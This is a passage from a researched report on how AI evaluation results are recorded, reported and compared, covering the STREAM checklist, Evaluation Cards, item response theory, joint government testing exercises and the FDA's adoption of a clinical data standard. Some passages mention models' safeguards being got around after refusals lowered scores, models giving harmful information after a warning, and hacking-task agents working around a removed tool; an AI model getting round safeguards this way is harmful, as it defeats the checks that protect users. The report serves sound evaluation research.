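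The July guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of governments whose advice on prompts and scoring the first section mentioned. It is the Network's first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The International Network advises evaluators to keep:

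- full logs of what the model received and produced, with separate logs for any AI judge that scored the answers
- the version of the model and the company that ran it
- the exact version of the evaluation code
- the prompt templates, model settings and scoring rules
- a label on each run that shows whether it was for debugging, tuning or the final result.

An evaluator could keep all these records, as advised, and still publish only an average. But anyone who later got access to the logs could work out how the evaluator had produced that average.

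The Network also recommends that evaluators who adjust prompts to get the best out of a model do so on one set of questions and calculate the final score on another, so that they do not tailor the prompts to the test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final score. With the made-up science test of 500 questions, that would leave 100 to 150 for scoring, and the standard error of a 72% score would rise from 2.0 points to between 3.7 and 4.5. Evaluators who divided the test differently would also report scores on different questions, so each report needs to identify the questions used for the final score.

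The guidance does not cover agents, although the Network notes that many of its practices apply to them. It also leaves out tests of safeguards, of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, and of how much a model helps people carry out a task. Developers base important claims on such tests. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of safety evaluations, which measure a model's tendency to cause or contribute to harm.

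NIST has begun to fill one of these gaps. In November it published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people, which is open for comment until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI.) Another NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), covers public documentation more generally.

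In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department, ISED, proposes that for any kind of evaluation, evaluators disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest matters because many published scores come from the company that built the model. ISED also warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage evaluators to game them.

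### Objections to the NIST draft

The Princeton researchers objected that the draft concentrates on accuracy and neglects reliability, meaning whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, recognises when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. In an invented example, two agents attempt 100 tasks five times each. The first always passes the same 70 tasks, while the second has a 70% chance of passing any task on any attempt. Both score about 70%, but the first passes 70 tasks on all five attempts and the second only about 17 (0.7 to the fifth power is about 0.168). A company could give the first agent the tasks it handles well and keep the others for people, but it could not divide the work this way with the second, which is equally likely to fail at any task.

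The draft treats the number of attempts mainly as a choice between cost and precision. The researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, and they want reports to show how much results vary on each task. In more than 500 runs of 14 models, they found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while reliability barely improved. They were recommending their own framework, and they call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. However, the example of the two agents does not depend on those findings.

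The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups raised a different objection. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) argues that the draft offers too little guidance on testing for discrimination. NFHA had tried out the draft in a test of whether language models steered homebuyers towards different houses because of race. It concluded that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure, because a well-run and fully documented test can still miss the harm that matters.

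The groups also want evaluators in areas such as housing and lending to report results separately by race, sex, disability and other protected characteristics. An overall average can hide differences between subgroups, as it did in the blood pressure trials.

NFHA's test used a language model as the judge, and the provider could withdraw that model at any time. If a report names the exact judge, readers know how the evaluator scored the answers, but nobody can repeat the scoring once that judge is withdrawn. The evaluator would have to keep the tested model's answers and have another judge grade them.

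### STREAM and tests of dangerous skills

Many AI companies test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and use the results to justify releasing them. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of this kind, after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They cite CONSORT as a precedent. STREAM has six parts:

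| Part | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test relates to, the score that would settle the question, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, how people wrote the marking criteria, and how well the graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and how the testers tried to get the best performance |
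| Performance | Average or maximum scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty |
| Comparison | The scores of people on the same test and how the testers recruited them, or a reason for having no human scores |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, and any notable disagreement about it |

The full checklist has 28 questions, but no single test requires all of them. For example, some apply only if people graded the test answers, and others only if a model did.

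The question about safeguards matters because a low score may reflect refusals, as in the Cybench test, and someone might later get around the safeguards.

Changes to a public benchmark can mislead readers in a similar way. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's report on its o3 model, which used a modified version of ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures. OpenAI had replaced the multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. The new version may well be a better test, but its scores should not be compared directly with scores on the original.

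*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by Reed and two co-authors, is the only comparison so far of developers' reports with the checklist. It covers the reports for o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025 and among the most detailed available. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, so every developer could have improved its report by adding details of the kind found in the other two. All three were weak on examples of test material and on a detailed list of the conditions under which the developers elicited the model's performance.

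These reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison shows what developers disclosed without a checklist and cannot show whether STREAM changed anything. Reed also helped write STREAM. The reports' shared weakness on elicitation still matters, because prompts, tools and budgets can change a score a lot.

Evaluators leave some details out deliberately, because detailed questions about making a weapon could help someone make one, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have discussed a similar division of information, and the Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) sorts information from biological tests into what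 to publish, what to share with trusted experts and what to keep private. ISED suggests that evaluators who withhold questions explain how they created and checked them, possibly with made-up examples. These concerns would not normally justify leaving out the number of runs or the margin of error.

### Checking a headline score

Suppose a developer announces, "Model A scored 72% on our 500-question science test, averaged over five runs, up from 65% for its predecessor." The table compares this announcement with the three sets of recommendations that deal most directly with what to record or disclose.

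| Information | Recommended by | In the announcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | STREAM, International Network, ISED | No |
| Number of questions | STREAM | Yes, 500 |
| Sample question and answer | STREAM | No |
| Scoring method | STREAM, International Network, ISED | No |
| Exact model version | STREAM, International Network, ISED | No, only "Model A" |
| Prompts and settings | STREAM, International Network, ISED | No |
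| Whether safeguards were active | STREAM, International Network | No |
| Company that ran the model | International Network | No |
| Version of the evaluation code | International Network | No |
| Number of runs | STREAM, International Network | Yes, five |
| Margin of error | STREAM, International Network, ISED | No |
| A score for comparison | STREAM | Yes, the predecessor's |
| Evaluator's relationship to the developer | ISED | Yes, the developer ran the test |

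The announcement includes four of the 13 items. A reader can estimate one of the missing items, the margin of error, from the score and the number of questions. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a 7-point lead. But the developer may have let Model A reason for longer than its predecessor, and a reader cannot work that out from the published figures. Another laboratory could not repeat the test, because it would not know which version, prompt or scoring method to use.

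Readers can also misuse a reported margin of error. In ISED's example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. If another model gets 87 right, the intervals overlap, and ISED says there may be no statistical reason to think either model is better. That is sensible when a reader has only the two averages, but intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

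Suppose the second model gets 91 right. Its interval, about 84% to 95%, still overlaps with the first model's. Now suppose the results for each question show that the second model correctly answered every question the first one did, plus eight more. If the models were equally good, the chance of all eight differences favoring the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or less than 1%. Publishing results for each question, as the NIST draft suggests, therefore lets readers detect differences they would miss if they had only the two averages and their margins of error.

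### Evaluation Cards

Filling in a checklist takes time, and developers have to repeat much of the work for each new form. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation Cards* that documentation of this kind has rarely caught on. One such form is Eval Factsheets, a 2025 questionnaire about who made an evaluation, what it covers and how it works. *Evaluation Cards* classifies both Eval Factsheets and STREAM as partial reporting frameworks that do not store results.

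Evaluation Cards, from the same coalition as Every Eval Ever, are filled in automatically as far as possible. Reuel and colleagues extracted 730 recommendations from 52 papers on how to evaluate AI or report the results. They turned those that would leave a trace in published material into 28 fields. Software fills the fields with test results from Every Eval Ever and with descriptions of benchmarks that a language model has taken from papers and websites. The cards leave decisions with no published trace, such as changes made during a pilot run, to other kinds of documentation.

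The software also works out exactly what each score refers to. For example, the 0.994 in "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" is the model's accuracy on the advanced section of a 500-question version of the benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Matching model names is riskier, because the software has to recognise "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as variants of one name without losing the date in the second, which identifies the version.

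Readers of the cards can choose between a technical view and a summary. When settings are missing, the technical view lists them, and the summary says that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model. The cards do not grade developers or set a pass mark.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They checked four things:

| Question | Finding |
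|---|---|
| Could someone else rerun the test? | 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting |
| Is the benchmark well documented? | The median benchmark had 10.7% of the 28 fields filled in |
| Who reported the result? | Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark |
| Do different organisations' scores agree? | In 94 of 181 cases (51.9%), they differed by more than 5% |

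For the first question, Reuel and colleagues grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6% of these, and the temperature was missing from 93.9%. Even a result with everything they checked for might be hard to reproduce, because they did not check for the hardware or the random seed, a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices.

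The gap was wider when developers tested their own models. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported results. On average, the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none. This may exaggerate how secretive developers are. Outside evaluators often use a harness whose logs convert automatically, but whoever copied a developer's score may have missed the settings.

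The 10.7% figure, about three fields out of 28, needs more caution. The software had matched descriptions to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so most of the documentation fields were bound to be empty for the other 424. The median benchmark is therefore probably one of those 424, and its creators may have documented it well elsewhere. Two fields, a link to a plan registered before the test and a note on whether the benchmark is still maintained, were empty for every benchmark.

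The disagreement between organisations is more worrying, although it is based on a small sample. Reuel and colleagues also report that scores diverged in only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairings that several parties had tested. That lower figure is less informative because different organisations had reported the same measure in only 181 cases, so most of the pairings had no comparable scores. The 5% threshold also does not account for chance. On a benchmark with 45 tasks, such as CORE-Bench Hard, a difference of three tasks exceeds it.

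Reporting was worst for agent benchmarks. None of their results recorded the plan the agent followed or the limits on its run, such as a cap on time or tokens. Agent benchmarks also had the highest share of results that came only from the developer, at 15.1%, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. Outsiders are therefore least likely to notice a discrepancy in the tests where the scaffold and the budget can affect the score most.

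## Can AI results be compared without a common standard?

When scores are published without the test settings, evaluators can still compare models by retesting them all themselves. They can also link scores from different tests statistically, or run the same test with other institutes and find out why any results differ. None of these approaches requires a common data standard, but each supports only certain comparisons.

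### One evaluator, one set-up

Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and government bodies such as UK AISI each use their own software to run many models on the same questions. If one evaluator scores every model by the same rule, the gaps between models cannot come from differences in scoring rules. The evaluator can also store the results in any format, because nobody else has to combine them with other results.

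Without a common standard, an evaluator's rankings hold only within its own results. Suppose evaluator 1 runs a science test on models A and B, which score 72% and 68%. Evaluator 2 runs the same test with less time on models C and D, which score 70% and 64%. Leaving chance aside, a reader can rank A above B and C above D. The reader can't tell whether C is better than B, because nobody knows how much the shorter time limit lowered C's score.

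Clinical trials largely avoid this problem because each has its own comparison group. If one trial's equipment adds 3 mmHg to every blood pressure reading, the error is the same in the drug and placebo groups, so the difference between them is still correct. Two AI evaluators have a similar basis for comparison only if they test at least one model in common.

NIST is now setting up single-evaluator testing on a larger scale. On 27 July 2026 it launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have not seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can volunteer their models and see how they compare with competitors under the same criteria. Researchers can also contribute datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them. The programme starts with models that interpret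 both images and text, and its first subjects are quantum science, genomics and public safety video.

Because the data is secret, a model cannot do well by having seen the questions in training. The secrecy also makes AITE's results harder to combine with other results, because outsiders cannot run the same questions or match them to their own. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases and will accept only a few outside models and tasks at first. It warns that results on so few datasets do not predict how a model will perform in real use.

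### Linking scores from different tests

Schools have long had to compare pupils who sat different exams. Psychologists developed item response theory to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* notes. The simplest version gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b. The chance that the model answers correctly depends only on the gap between them:

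P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

Suppose model A answers 73% of the questions on an easy test, where every question has a difficulty of 0. Its ability is therefore about 1. Model B answers only 50% on a hard test, where every question has a difficulty of 1.5, so its ability is 1.5. The formula also predicts how each model would have done on the other test:

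| | Ability | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 73% (measured) | 38% (predicted) |
| Model B | 1.5 | 82% (predicted) | 50% (measured) |

Model B is stronger than model A, although its published score is 23 points lower. A leaderboard that ranked models by average score would put A first. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found in simulations that simple averages can fail badly when many results are missing and the questions vary in difficulty. It leaves testing on real data to future work.

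The example assumes that the difficulties are 0 and 1.5. In practice, analysts have to estimate both the difficulties and the abilities from the same results. The formula uses only the gap between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would fit the data equally well. An analyst who had only A's results on the easy test and B's on the hard one would have to choose a zero point for each test separately. If the analyst set both difficulties to 0, A's estimated ability would be 1 and B's would be 0, which reverses their ranking.

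The two tests can be linked through a model that took both. Suppose model C scores 62% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. The formula puts C's ability 0.5 units above the difficulty of the easy test and 1 unit below that of the hard test, so the hard test is 1.5 units harder. Shared questions can link the tests in the same way.

The link depends on C's results. Suppose the evaluator who ran the hard test gave C too few tokens, so that it scored 12% instead of 27%. The hard test would then seem 2.5 units harder than the easy one, and B's estimated ability would rise from 1.5 to 2.5. That estimate would be right if the token limit had handicapped B as much as C. Linking can therefore correct for a set-up that makes a test harder for every model by the same amount, but not for one that affects some models more than others. Results for two Claude models on CORE-Bench Hard suggested that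 scaffolds can have such uneven effects.

### What researchers have linked so far

Batzner and colleagues applied the one-parameter formula to three benchmarks in the Every Eval Ever database that had results for single questions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 | 69 |
| Wordle Arena (word puzzles) | 63 | 46 |
| JudgeBench (judging other models' answers) | 350 | 55 |

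They concluded that Wordle Arena's items were generally harder and more varied than those in the other benchmarks, and suggested that models might soon master GPQA while still struggling with the puzzles. The finding about variety is sound if the formula fits, but the comparison of difficulty is weaker because they fitted each benchmark separately. Without a link between the scales, items can look hard only because weaker models attempted them. The shared format made it easier to run the same analysis three times, but did not put the results on one scale.

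Epoch AI does use a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Capabilities Index, which uses average scores on whole benchmarks instead of results for single questions:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a small improvement in capability can take a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep.

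Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. They included only models tested on at least four benchmarks, to get more overlap between tests. To fix the scale, they gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index uses different units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

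The capability estimates also account for 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), which were not used to make the estimates. The median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

The method assumes that one number can describe everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but defend the assumption as the simplest place to start. Claude models did better than the method predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Programming benchmarks are therefore a better guide than the index for someone choosing a model for programming.

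Epoch AI uses consistent set-ups in its own tests, but the outside results it adds to the index generally come from different scaffolds for different models. When a model has several scores on one benchmark, the index uses the highest, whatever the settings or provider. Taking the highest makes sense if the aim is to find out what a model can do, but it favours models tested more often. If chance moves each score by about 2 points, the highest of five will be about 2.3 points too high on average.

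The index is therefore better for tracking progress over several years than for distinguishing between models of similar capability. At the time of the study, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of one another, less than a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Statistical models need assumptions

A related technique helps evaluators decide how far a result applies beyond the questions in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

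Suppose a model gets 360 of the 500 science questions right and always gives the same answers. Its benchmark accuracy is 72%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy is estimated at 72%, with a standard error of 2 points, because it might have scored higher or lower on another 500 questions. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark even if there is little evidence that either is better at science.

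Keller and colleagues tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks and analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which can estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. This method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averages but had narrower margins of error. The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check. NIST concludes that no single formula suits every evaluation.

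GPQA's question writers labelled their questions by difficulty, but the labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. Analysts therefore cannot rely on such labels to put two tests on one scale when the tests have no models or questions in common.

Item response theory also assumes that, once a model's ability is known, success on one question does not help predict success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be doubtful for AI benchmarks. For example, if ten tasks all use the same faulty tool, an agent that cannot work around the fault will fail all ten. The analysis would count these failures as ten separate pieces of evidence about the agent's ability, when they are closer to one.

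Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also question whether AI benchmark data suit the method. A school exam may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions, whereas JudgeBench had 350 questions and only 55 models. Many of those models may also be closely related, for example as versions from the same developer, and so provide less independent information than 55 pupils would.

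### When governments run the same test

Statistical linking can adjust for some differences between evaluators but cannot explain them. Government institutes have looked for explanations by testing the same models together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, ran its first joint exercise in October and November 2024. Its paper *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how American, British and Singaporean teams tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. Their benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

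| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (score out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Prompt for SQuAD2.0 | Basic instructions and four worked examples | Basic instructions | Detailed instructions, with step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same examples, yet their first results differed by 6.5 points. The three teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to the way the software picked out the final answer. After they addressed these, Singapore's score for the same model rose by 6.3 points.

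On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered, so they did not try to remove the gap between their scores. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and scored more than 9 points higher than the British team. Neither score is wrong. The British result shows how well the model does with simple instructions, and the American result is closer to the best it can do.

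In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would respond safely to harmful requests in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia ran their own in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese to see whether a slightly different computing set-up changed the results. Each institute checked the answers in languages its staff knew, and another language model also judged them. This judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but in no more than 5% in English. The disagreements often arose when the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning.

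The reviewers also found that a translated question could stop testing what it was meant to test. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe copyright by copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's institute reviewed the Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where Eliot's copyright expired in 2016. Helping with the request would have been harmless there, so whether an answer counted as a failure could depend on the country.

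### Changing one setting at a time

In the third exercise, the British, European and Australian institutes ran two open models, called E and F, on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and the easier Intercode (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). They agreed to start with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and then changed one setting at a time.

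| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Model E did worse, while model F changed little |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Different prompts | Slightly lower scores, with no significant effect overall |
| One tool removed | No significant effect overall, but far more tokens used |

Most of the settings mattered less than the testers had expected. When they removed the tool for running Python programs, for example, the agents found other ways to run them, and scores hardly changed. But on Intercode, removing the tool led model E to use 13 times as many tokens and model F to use 120 times as many.

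These results may not apply to stronger models. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but it had been using them unproductively, so a larger token budget did not help. Other studies of hacking agents have found that performance keeps improving with larger budgets. UK AISI's summary of the third exercise, *International joint testing exercise*, warns that a low token limit could cause evaluators to underestimate more capable models.

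The models still differed even with an agreed starting point. Model F had additional settings that prevented it from choosing unlikely words, and model E did not, which may explain why a higher temperature affected only E. The summary reverses the two labels and reports F as the sensitive one, so someone who relied on it could adjust the wrong model.

Joint testing provides the best evidence about why scores differ, because the teams can examine one another's code and rerun the tests. But it is slow. In the first exercise, experts from three governments met weekly to compare one model's results on a few benchmarks. The teams also relied on some common tools, such as British code that converted the models' messages and tool calls into Inspect's standard form for the hacking tests. Joint testing therefore partly creates a common protocol rather than replacing the need for one.

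### Can equal treatment be unfair?

The strongest objection to uniform testing is that the same prompt can suit one model and handicap another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends comparable scoring in every case but lets prompts and settings differ when evaluators want to measure each model's best performance.

In an invented safety test, a developer wants to know which of two models could carry out a cyberattack. It will add safeguards to any model that completes at least half of the tasks. The testers try two prompts:

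| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 55% | 50% | 55% |

If the testers used only prompt 1, they would add safeguards to B and release A without them. But an attacker could use any prompt, so A is at least as worrying as B. The Network's rule therefore gives the right answer to this question, and relying on identical prompts would be dangerous.

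Allowing different prompts also makes the results depend on how hard the testers tried. If they tested 30 prompts on model A and two on model B, A's lead might reflect the extra effort. The Network advises evaluators to record each change they try, the reason for it and its effect, which at least lets readers see such an imbalance. A fairer comparison would also give each model a similar amount of testers' time and computing power.

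Even then, the best result shows only what the testers managed to get from the model. If A scores 60%, it can complete at least 60% of the tasks under those conditions, but it may be able to do better with a different setup. UK AISI recommends trying settings on a few representative tasks for each model before the full test, and setting the token limit above the point where more tokens stop helping.

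The other half of the Network's rule is that scoring should always be comparable. The standard for a correct answer should be the same for every model, but evaluators may need different software for different models to apply it. For example, a program that looks for an answer after the word "Answer:" will mark a model wrong for writing "The result is 42", even if 42 is correct. A language model used as a judge can have a similar bias, as the Japanese and Telugu results show. The Network also recommends checking automated judges against human judgements on a sample of answers.

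A common data standard does not require a common measurement protocol. Two clinical trials can give different doses and still record them in the same SDTM table, and an evaluation log can have one prompt field that contains different text for each model. The conflict is only over the protocol, and even there, evaluators could agree on a procedure for choosing prompts without agreeing on the prompts.

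### Is it too early for standards?

Evaluators who would rather wait before adopting a common standard can point to how quickly methods are changing. UK AISI describes the testing of agents as "nascent". In the third exercise, Seah and colleagues gave the AI judges a list of ways an agent could fail, then had to rewrite it because some successful outcomes also triggered the failure labels. A standard adopted a few months earlier might have made the faulty list compulsory. Early choices can also last for decades, as in medicine, where drug companies still have to send the FDA their data in a file format from the 1980s.

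Human reviewers do not always agree on what counts as success, either. In the third exercise, for example, testers had to decide whether an agent that sent a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name had done something harmless or leaked personal information. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* describes a later joint exercise that explored such disagreements in more detail. A common scoring rule would not make results more meaningful until evaluators settle these disagreements, although the results would look more comparable.

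The case against waiting is that evaluators are already producing results and may not keep the data later researchers will need. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for requiring evaluators to publish results for each question in a standard form. Researchers can use these results, but not averages, to check whether each question separates strong models from weak ones and to investigate whether a benchmark measures the intended skill or something else, such as a model's familiarity with the question format.

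The longer a common standard is delayed, the harder the problem also becomes to fix. Each new format needs a converter, and organisations that have built software around their own format have more to lose by changing it. Converters can reconcile some of the formats later, as they did for old clinical trials, but they cannot recover deleted logs. Rerunning the test may also be impossible, because developers withdraw old models.

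The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of standard. The case for waiting to standardize measurement protocols is strong, especially for agents, because evaluators are still learning which prompts, tools and budgets give useful results. The case is much weaker for record-keeping, because whatever protocol evaluators eventually choose, they will need to know which model was tested, what it received, what it did and how it was scored.

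A data standard can be premature if its fields are badly chosen. Every Eval Ever's schema still had unresolved problems in July, and making that version compulsory would have spread them. Evaluators could instead publish results for individual questions in any documented format and keep the original logs while the schema develops. Researchers would have to convert more data, but the information would still exist.

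## What made drug companies adopt a standard, and does AI have an equivalent?

In 2004, the FDA began encouraging drug companies to submit trial data in SDTM, but it made the format compulsory only for trials that started after 17 December 2016. AI evaluators now have usable formats that nobody has to adopt, which is roughly the position the drug industry was in early in that period.

### Twelve years of encouragement

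Companies had reasons to adopt the standard before the FDA required it. Applied Clinical Trials reports that in 2006 CDISC and the research firm Gartner, with support from the American drug industry's trade association, estimated that CDISC's standards could save up to 60% of the resources needed for a single study and up to 80% of those needed for its start-up stage. CDISC was promoting its own product when it helped produce these estimates.

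Applications with SDTM data also sometimes did better at FDA. FDA's *Assessment of the Impact of Electronic Submissions and Data Standards*, written by the consultancy Booz Allen, found that in one category FDA approved 61% of applications with SDTM data in the first round of review, compared with 50% of those without. The standard may not have caused the difference, because experienced companies may have been more likely to use it and better at preparing applications.

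Eric Siemers of Eli Lilly told Alzforum that switching to a common standard had an upfront cost but could make companies more efficient in the end. R&D World's *The FDA's Regulatory Clock Is Ticking* describes a survey in which 53% of respondents named building governance processes as their main organisational challenge. Companies also struggled to hire people who knew the standards, and some study teams did not want to give up their old methods.

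Voluntary use of SDTM seems to have reached about half and then grown slowly. Alzforum reported that about half of trial datasets followed SDTM in 2010 and 2011. In fiscal year 2016, the last before FDA required SDTM, 54% of applications to its drug centre and 33% of those to its biologics centre, which handles products such as vaccines, contained SDTM data. The earlier figure is a share of datasets and the later ones are shares of applications, so they are only roughly comparable. The later figures also overstate use, because an application counted if it contained even one study in SDTM.

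Companies almost never voluntarily used SEND, CDISC's standard for animal studies. By the end of fiscal year 2016, FDA had received only nine submissions that used it.

### How the standard became compulsory

Drug companies pay FDA fees that help fund its reviews, under a law that Congress periodically renews. According to the Institute of Medicine, the 2012 renewal required FDA to develop standard clinical terminology through open standards organisations, aiming to finish by fiscal year 2017. The renewal also called on FDA to publish guidance on the formats companies must use. FDA's *CDER Data Standards Strategy 2015-2017* confirms that the agency had agreed to base the terminology for individual diseases on CDISC's standards. CFAST's disease guides were part of this work.

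By then, many companies had a stake in CDISC's standards, built up through years of voluntary use before FDA made any standard compulsory. FDA's *CBER/CDER Study Data Standards for Regulatory Submissions Position Statement* acknowledged that companies had spent a decade investing in the skills and systems to use them. When FDA asked for comments on a future format for submissions, an overwhelming number of respondents preferred a CDISC format to a rival from HL7, according to Pink Sheet.

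FDA's guidance documents are normally only recommendations, but *Providing Regulatory Submissions In Electronic Format* (2021) is binding because Congress authorised the agency to set electronic formats through guidance, provided it gave at least two years' notice. FDA may refuse an application whose data do not meet the required standards. A company can ask to use an older version of a standard, but it cannot be exempted from the standards altogether.

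| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2004 | FDA begins to encourage the use of SDTM |
| 2012 | Congress renews the user-fee law, with its demand for standard terminology |
| December 2014 | FDA publishes the binding guidance |
| December 2016 | The requirement begins for studies in applications to sell a drug |
| December 2017 | The requirement begins for studies in companies' applications to test a drug in people |
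| April 2020 | Japan requires CDISC standards in all new drug applications |
| September 2021 | FDA begins to reject submissions that fail its automated checks |

The American rule depends on when a study started, and Japan's depends on when the company applies. If a company applied to both regulators in 2021 with a trial that began in 2015, the FDA would have accepted the data in the company's own format, but Japan's regulator would not have. *Getting Ready for Successful Submissions* (2018), by ICON, a company that runs trials for drug makers, therefore treats converting data from older trials as a central part of planning an application.

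### What changed after the requirement

The effect is easiest to see in animal studies, which hardly anyone had submitted in standard form before. FDA's *CDER SEND Webinar June 2020* (2020) gives the number of applications containing SEND data in each of the next three years:

| Year | Applications to test a drug in people | Applications to sell a drug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 21 | 4 | 25 |
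| 2018 | 151 | 22 | 173 |
| 2019 | 493 | 46 | 539 |

The effect on SDTM is harder to measure because many companies already used it, and trials that started before the deadline remained exempt even if FDA received their data years later. FDA's June 2026 assessment reports nearly 100% compliance with its required folder structure for electronic applications, but a company can use the right folders without putting its data in SDTM.

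For almost five years, FDA did not automatically reject submissions that broke its basic rules. Chen and Crandall (2021), in *FDA Conformance Analysis and Upcoming Implementation of Technical Rejection Criteria*, applied two of the planned checks to 3,503 submissions from 2020 and found that 46% failed. The usual fault was a missing trial summary, a small file giving the study's start date. Most of the missing files were for animal studies, and often the company had sent only a written report of the study. The 46% therefore does not mean that nearly half of companies were ignoring SDTM.

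The FDA sent warnings from March 2021 and began rejecting submissions on 15 September. It rejected 100 in the first six weeks (Crandall, 2021, *FDA Study Data Technical Rejection Update*). The failure rate at its drug centre fell from 43% in the first half of September to 21% in the second half. It rose to 37% in early November, then stayed between 9% and 16% until mid-March, when the figures end (FDA, 2022).

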